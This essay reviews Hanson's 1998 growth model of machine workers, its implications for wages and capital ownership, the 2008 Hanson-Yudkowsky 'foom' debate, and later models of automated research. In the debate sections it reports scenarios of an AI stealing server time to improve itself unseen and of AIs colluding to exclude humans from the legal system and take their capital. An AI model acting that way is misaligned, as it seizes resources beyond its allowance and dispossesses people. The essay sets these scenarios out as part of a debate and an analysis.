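Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, get a similar rise and fall from a model with an elasticity below one. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is their term for AI that can do every task a human can.) The model ranks tasks by the computing power a machine needs to do them. Automation lowers wages by pushing people into fewer tasks, while investment in new capital raises wages by making work in those tasks more valuable. If machines can do every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete, and output goes on to grow by 18 percent a year. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about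 three.

The collapse can also be temporary. In another of their scenarios, a burst of automation lowers wages, but many hard tasks remain, and wages start to recover in about the ninth year, once investment has caught up. Wages do worse when a factor of production is in fixed supply. When Korinek and Suh gave natural resources a 10 percent share, wages peaked after about ten years even at an ordinary pace of automation.

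After the collapse, wages in their main scenarios settle at a low level, whereas Hanson's keep falling. Wages settle because their machines do not get cheaper relative to output. That level depends on the calibration, and Trammell and Korinek show that two versions of such a model can fit the same past data equally well but imply different wages after full automation. The prediction that wages rise and then fall is therefore better supported than any estimate of how far they fall.

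Restrepo is more optimistic about wages. In his model they also end up at the cost of the computing needed to replace a worker, and labor's share of income falls to zero, but total wages stay above their level before AGI. To prove this, he imagines a group of workers who move to a zone without AGI and produce as they did before. They could earn their old wages there, so a competitive economy has to pay them at least as much to stay. The proof holds only if they need nothing scarce from outside the zone. If they need land, they have to outbid the AGI economy for it, and Restrepo accepts that the proof then fails. Hanson's diminishing returns amount to such a scarce input, which is why the two models give different results for wages even though the cost of computing sets wages in both.

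Restrepo also distinguishes two kinds of transition. If computing power is scarce, machines take over gradually and total wages rise along the way. If software is the constraint, each breakthrough can replace a whole occupation at once, and wages in that occupation can drop suddenly. Hanson's model describes the gradual kind, because it is driven by a smooth fall in prices. But hardware is already cheap compared with human wages, which makes the abrupt kind more likely.

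Reserving jobs for people would help wages in some of these models. With Hanson's 5 percent of exclusively human work, his parameters imply that wages roughly halve in the first two years of falling prices, regain their old level two to three years later, and then rise with output. Korinek and Suh describe "nostalgic jobs", such as priest and judge, that a society might keep human even when machines could do them. They find that limiting automation can keep wages growing, but the lost output mounts until the economy is giving up almost all of its potential. Restrepo doubts that preferences alone would be enough. He thinks customers would accept a machine therapist or doctor if it were good enough, so pay in such jobs cannot exceed the machine's cost. Only a legal ban, or customers who refuse machines at any price, would remove that limit.

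### Who owns the machines

Hanson noted that human incomes could rise rapidly even as wages collapse, provided that people keep a constant fraction of all capital. Income per person would then grow by about 43 percent a year. His model gives some reason to expect that people as a group would keep their share. A machine worker earns just enough to cover its own cost, so even a free machine that repays its debts would have nothing left to invest and could not gradually buy out the humans.

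The assumption is much less safe for individuals. Capital as a whole grows by 45 percent a year, so an owner's wealth has to grow that fast to keep the same share of the total. If the interest rate is 48 percent, the owner can spend only 3 percent of the wealth each year. Someone who spends the whole return keeps a constant income, but their share of the world's capital halves every 18 months.

Suppose two people each earn $50,000 when wages start to halve every two years. One also has $100,000 invested and follows the 3 percent rule. That person's spending falls from $53,000 to about $29,000 after three years, nearly recovers after six, and passes $250,000 within ten. The other has no savings and lives on about $6,000 after six years and $1,600 after ten, even though average human income has risen enormously in the meantime.

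Saving habits would probably widen the gap. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live mainly on wages save a smaller share of their income than people who live mainly on capital. So even if the human share of capital stays constant, anyone who enters the transition with only their labor to sell could become destitute unless governments redistribute. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing its returns.

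## What did the Foom debate and later growth models take from the paper?

In all of Hanson's equations, a machine worker is a cheaper replacement for a human one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had called the scenario a "Weak Singularity" in 1998, attacked this assumption in 2008. That November and December, he and Hanson argued on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared, about whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it would soon outstrip the rest of the world. They called such rapid self-improvement "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and some of the comments.

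Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. It picks a set of tools that help improve one another, keeps the main improvements to itself, and emerges only when its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build ever better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but lost most of its funding a few years later and displaced nobody. Hanson thought that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky attributed the failure to the team's output doing too little to speed up its further work.

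### The black-box objection

On 8 December Yudkowsky discussed the growth paper. He wrote that Hanson's analyses were full of "little black boxes assumed to be similar to humans", only more numerous and cheaper to build, teach and run. He added that they were not even faster than humans, "let alone smarter".

He argued that adding minds is different from improving them. Neurons run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors, so a far faster brain is physically possible. Ten thousand researchers cannot do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years. A human brain has four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, yet four chimpanzees do not equal one human.

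Hanson's model partly accounts for speed, because a machine that works ten times as fast as a human counts as ten workers. But the formula treats ten people working for one year and one person working for ten years as the same input. This matters little for answering telephones but much more for research, where one result often has to come before the next. The formula also cannot represent a machine that can do what no number of humans could do.

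Yudkowsky and Hanson misunderstood each other in parts of the exchange. Yudkowsky first said Hanson's new doubling time was six months, then changed it to a month after Hanson objected that he had guessed a week to a month. The doubling time in the paper's main example is 18 months, and the six months presumably came from its variant with larger product shares. Yudkowsky also described Moore's law in the model as exogenous, and Hanson answered that he had made it endogenous through learning by doing. Each was right about part of the paper, which has both an exogenous version, the source of the 18-month figure, and an endogenous one.

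Yudkowsky offered a rival model, which he called Moore's Researchers. If the people who improve computers are uploads running on those computers, each improvement also speeds up the researchers. If human engineers double computer speed every 18 months, and the uploads move to the new hardware after each doubling, the next doubling takes nine months and the one after it four and a half, so infinitely many would fit into three years. He wrote this as dy/dt = e^y, whose solution y = −ln(C − t) becomes infinite at time C. (The equation follows from Moore's law if y is the logarithm of computing power, although he had just used y for the power itself.) He expected the acceleration to last only as long as Moore's law would have held for human researchers.

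Hanson distrusted such "unvetted" abstractions, which no community of specialists had tried out on real problems. Yudkowsky replied that experience constrained the growth paper's mathematics no better than it constrained his own abstractions. He had a point about the most important part, the equation L = H + U, which produces the speed-up. Economists have used the Solow model for decades, but this equation describes an economy nobody has seen. Moore's Researchers is weaker still, because it assumes that chip development needs only faster thinking. Chip makers also have to run experiments and build factories, which don't speed up just because engineers think faster.

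Hanson's fuller reply came the next day in *Are AIs Homo Economicus?* (2008). He wrote that every usable model leaves out almost everything, so a critic has to show which omissions "would most mislead us". He found it odd to hear that economists assume agents are too human, since people usually complain that the agents in economic models are not human enough. To a first approximation, he argued, economists cannot tell whether those agents are humans or AIs.

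In the comments, Yudkowsky identified the omission as an AI's ability to expand its brain and redesign its own software. He expected much larger gains from that than from greater speed or numbers. Hanson answered that economists have detailed models of product improvement, which also cover better "mind parts". He said that how easily anyone could improve such parts, and how much the improvements would add to a mind's productivity, was "exactly the debate we've been having".

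This is a fair defence of economics but not of the 1998 model, which contains no mind parts. The model can represent better minds only by making a unit of machine labor cheaper, and in the main version that price falls at a fixed rate however good the machines become. Hanson himself called the paper an "early but crude attempt" during the debate. Yudkowsky had identified what the model lacked, but he had not measured how much a redesigned mind would gain, so he had not shown how much including it would change the result.

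Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, put the objection more carefully. He distinguished an intelligence explosion, in which smarter machines design still smarter ones, from a general economic speed-up, and gave Hanson's growth paper as an example of a speed-up. He noted that Hanson had not tried to model an agent smarter than any existing human, or asked whether such an agent could invent smarter ones. That is correct, but he also described the paper as about emulations of scanned human brains. Hanson's term "machine intelligence" covers AI programs too, and nothing in the equations depends on how a machine came to do human work.

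### Fast growth and one system pulling ahead

Near the end of the 2008 debate, Hanson accepted that the whole AI sector might grow very quickly if developers shared standards and content. But he found it hard to imagine one project "zooming vastly ahead of others", because that project would need a long series of powerful insights into the architecture of minds. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would make it about a million times more effective, and he thought even that would be nowhere near enough.

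The growth model cannot settle this disagreement because it treats output, computers and machine workers as world totals, without specifying who owns them. It also lets every investor buy machine workers at the same price, so Hanson assumed equal access to the technology rather than deriving it.

A foom is almost as hard to achieve in a fast-growing economy as in a slow one. Suppose one firm produces a thousandth of world output and the rest of the economy grows by 45 percent a year. To produce half of world output within a year, the firm would have to double in size about every 34 days. If the rest of the economy grew at today's 3.4 percent, the firm would have to double about every 36 days.

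In Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario, an AI rewrites its own software, or buys or steals time on existing servers, and becomes far more intelligent before anyone has to build a new chip factory. This could happen without a prior economic boom, so growth statistics would give no warning.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, works out the opposite case, in which progress reinforces itself across a whole industry but not inside any one laboratory. He divides how much an improvement speeds up later research by how quickly further progress gets harder. If the result is above one, improvements amplify from one development cycle to the next. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of two laboratories scores 0.7 from its own improvements and 0.4 from the other's. The effects would fade in either laboratory alone, but together they reach 1.1, and progress amplifies. This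 is close to the shared growth that Hanson described in 2008, but Burtsev derives it from the mathematics of stability, and the similarity is not evidence that he took it from Hanson.

Burtsev's equations also allow a single laboratory to score above one, so they do not exclude a foom, but they do limit its speed. However productive the research is, an improvement cannot contribute to the next one until developers have built and deployed a successor. With a score of two and a six-month development cycle, the effect of an improvement doubles every six months at best. A foom on Yudkowsky's timescale of weeks would need a development cycle of days.

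According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson did not find massive increases in growth rates implausible in the near future, but he thought a single superintelligent AI was very unlikely to cause them. He believed the brain consists of many different modules, so improving one adds little to the whole. He also expected any AI to need trade with others, who could then copy or complement its innovations. Large language models have since made his view of modules less convincing, because one general design now handles many kinds of mental work. His expectation that rivals would copy one another has held up better so far.

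Hanson also remarked in 2016 that social science models sometimes contain parameters that could in theory drive each other to explosive growth, but that this rarely happens in practice. The warning applies to his own learning-by-doing variant as much as to Yudkowsky's model.

In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson granted that AIs able to change their own design would be something new. But he argued that dozens of factors had come and gone over the past few million years, and growth had sped up greatly and lastingly only three times. He concluded that one more new factor was unlikely to produce a foom unless growth economics gave a reason to think it special. This is a reasonable starting point, though, as he said, three events can support only a weak presumption. Economists have since found reasons in growth theory to treat automated research as special.

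Yudkowsky thought Hanson had overlooked a more serious danger, that AIs as a group could leave humans behind and agree to cut them out of the legal system even if no AI pulled ahead of the others. Hanson replied that AIs would hesitate to damage institutions they also depended on to keep the peace among themselves. This dispute matters for the growth model because human incomes rise after the switch only through the capital that people still own. If AIs could take that capital, wages would collapse with nothing to replace them, even without a foom.

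### How growth theorists rebuilt the model

Hanson's clearest influence on growth theory is in the review by Trammell and Korinek, who name him as a source for two parts of their framework. One is the link between rising wages and the switch to machine workers. In the model that it inspired, a robot always costs the same amount of output. Investors start to build robots once capital per worker exceeds

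(cost of one robot) × α / (1 − α)

where α is now the share of equipment in production. If that share is a third and a robot costs $1 million, robots start to pay when the economy has $500,000 of equipment per worker.

Their other debt is the Cobb-Douglas treatment of a fixed factor such as land. Once machines can do all the work, everything except land can grow along with output. Output growth is then technology growth plus the capital share times output growth, which gives

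growth = technology growth / (1 − capital share)

Before automation, capital's share of income is about 33 percent, so with a constant population the economy grows 1.5 times as fast as technology. If land's share is 5 percent, automation raises capital's share to 95 percent, and the economy grows 20 times as fast as technology. With technology improving by 2 percent a year, economic growth rises from 3 percent to 40 percent a year.

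Hanson's second growth equation reduces to Trammell and Korinek's formula if computer prices are constant, but the two calculations reach a similar speed-up for different reasons. Hanson left 23 percent of output to inputs that cannot grow, and relied on Moore's law to overcome the drag. Trammell and Korinek leave only 5 percent and need no fall in computer prices. Their result depends on the size of this share as much as his depends on the computer price. With Hanson's 23 percent, their formula would give growth of only 8.7 percent in the same example.

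The formula gives the long-run growth rate, which an economy can take a very long time to reach. If people save a constant share of output and capital does not wear out, the growth rate of capital in this example rises each year by less than 2 percent of its current value. An economy where capital grew by 10 percent a year at the start would need about 55 years to reach 20 percent. With cheap machine workers or higher saving, it could start closer to 40 percent. The tenfold acceleration is therefore a sound result about the long run, but it does not imply that growth would jump to the new rate within a few years.

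### Machines that do research

In Hanson's main model, machine workers make everything except better technology. Their role in improving technology is central to *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Davidson asked whether world output might grow by more than 30 percent a year at some point before 2100.

Davidson started from the acceleration of growth over the past 10,000 years. More ideas raised output, higher output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. This loop broke around 1880 because richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore it if extra output paid for AI systems that did research. A simple curve fitted to past world output reaches infinity by 2047, which Davidson treated as a sign of acceleration rather than a forecast. He concluded that explosive growth this century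 was plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation was plausible too. Economists in the most detailed survey he found were more sceptical. All of them gave at least a 90 percent chance that growth per person would average less than 5 percent a year until 2100, although the survey had not asked them about advanced AI.

Davidson also took models built for ordinary growth, let capital replace labor in them, and found that most then predicted explosive growth. Hanson had done much the same to the Solow model in 1998. The similarity does not show that Davidson drew on Hanson, since economists have made the basic point in many settings, as Trammell and Korinek note.

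Whether automated research leads to an explosion depends on how much extra research effort speeds up progress (λ) relative to how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances (β). For the economy as a whole, Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate of about one third for the ratio λ/β. At that ratio, if machines took over research but people still did the production, long-run technology growth would rise only from a third of population growth to a half. With a population growing by 1 percent a year, technology growth would rise from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year, although there could be a burst of faster progress first.

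The result changes if machines also take over production. With research done entirely by capital, their condition for explosive growth amounts to

λ/β > 1 − capital share

The right-hand side is about 0.67 at today's capital share, but falls to 0.05 with full automation and a land share of 5 percent. An estimate of one third is below the first value and far above the second. So even if ideas are getting harder to find, automating production and research together could make growth accelerate without limit. Hanson's model gives a steady growth rate of 45 percent only because it leaves technology out of this feedback loop.

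In some industries, progress may feed on itself without help from the rest of the economy. Trammell and Korinek report a ratio of about five for computer chips and above one for AI software, which would be high enough for this if research effort were the only input. They add that research may also need data from real economic activity, such as records of how people learn on the job, in which case millions of machine researchers would have to wait for it.

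*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) connects such industries in a network, where research in one sector makes research in others more productive. Better software might speed up chip design, for instance, and better chips would then speed up software research. A second loop runs through the economy, because higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

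Korinek and his coauthors ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, in which they fully automated software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors. Output became infinite within six years. They treat this as a mathematical singularity, and a real economy would run into some limit first. Bottlenecks did not reverse the result as long as tasks were automated fast enough. Korinek knew Hanson's paper, having reviewed it with Trammell, but the mechanism comes from another line of growth theory, in which technology depends on the number of researchers.

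The six-year figure is much less certain than the existence of the loops. Nobody has yet estimated the condition for self-sustaining acceleration with the economic loop included, or measured the return to research when growth is not steady, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists both as work still to do. Growth is by definition not steady during an explosion, so estimates from the past may not apply.

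Economists have also begun to separate the two kinds of progress that Yudkowsky accused Hanson of confusing. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) defines capability as the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform, and efficiency as the research output per unit of computing power on those tasks. Hanson's model includes the equivalent of higher efficiency, which is like having more machine researchers. Higher capability increases the range of tasks they can perform. This distinction covers part of Yudkowsky's objection, but an AI that can do every research task may still be unable to think of things no human could.

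### Hanson's paper in the debate over explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu use Hanson's result as an earlier example of fast growth from machine workers, but their argument does not depend on it. They leave several questions open, including how economically valuable superhuman abilities would be and how fast automation could happen. If superhuman abilities prove very valuable, a model like Hanson's, which counts machine labor in human equivalents, will underestimate growth.

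They are also unsure about physical bottlenecks, but Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of their review, treats many claims about physical limits as weak because resource use is now far below those limits. Regulation is a more serious doubt. Governments could restrict AI enough to prevent a large acceleration, though the rewards for developing it are high, many actors could develop it, and better algorithms keep lowering the cost. In Hanson's model, if the law let the number of machine workers grow only as fast as the human population, total labor would grow at that rate too, and the economy would go back to growing by 4.3 percent a year, even with machines able to do every job.
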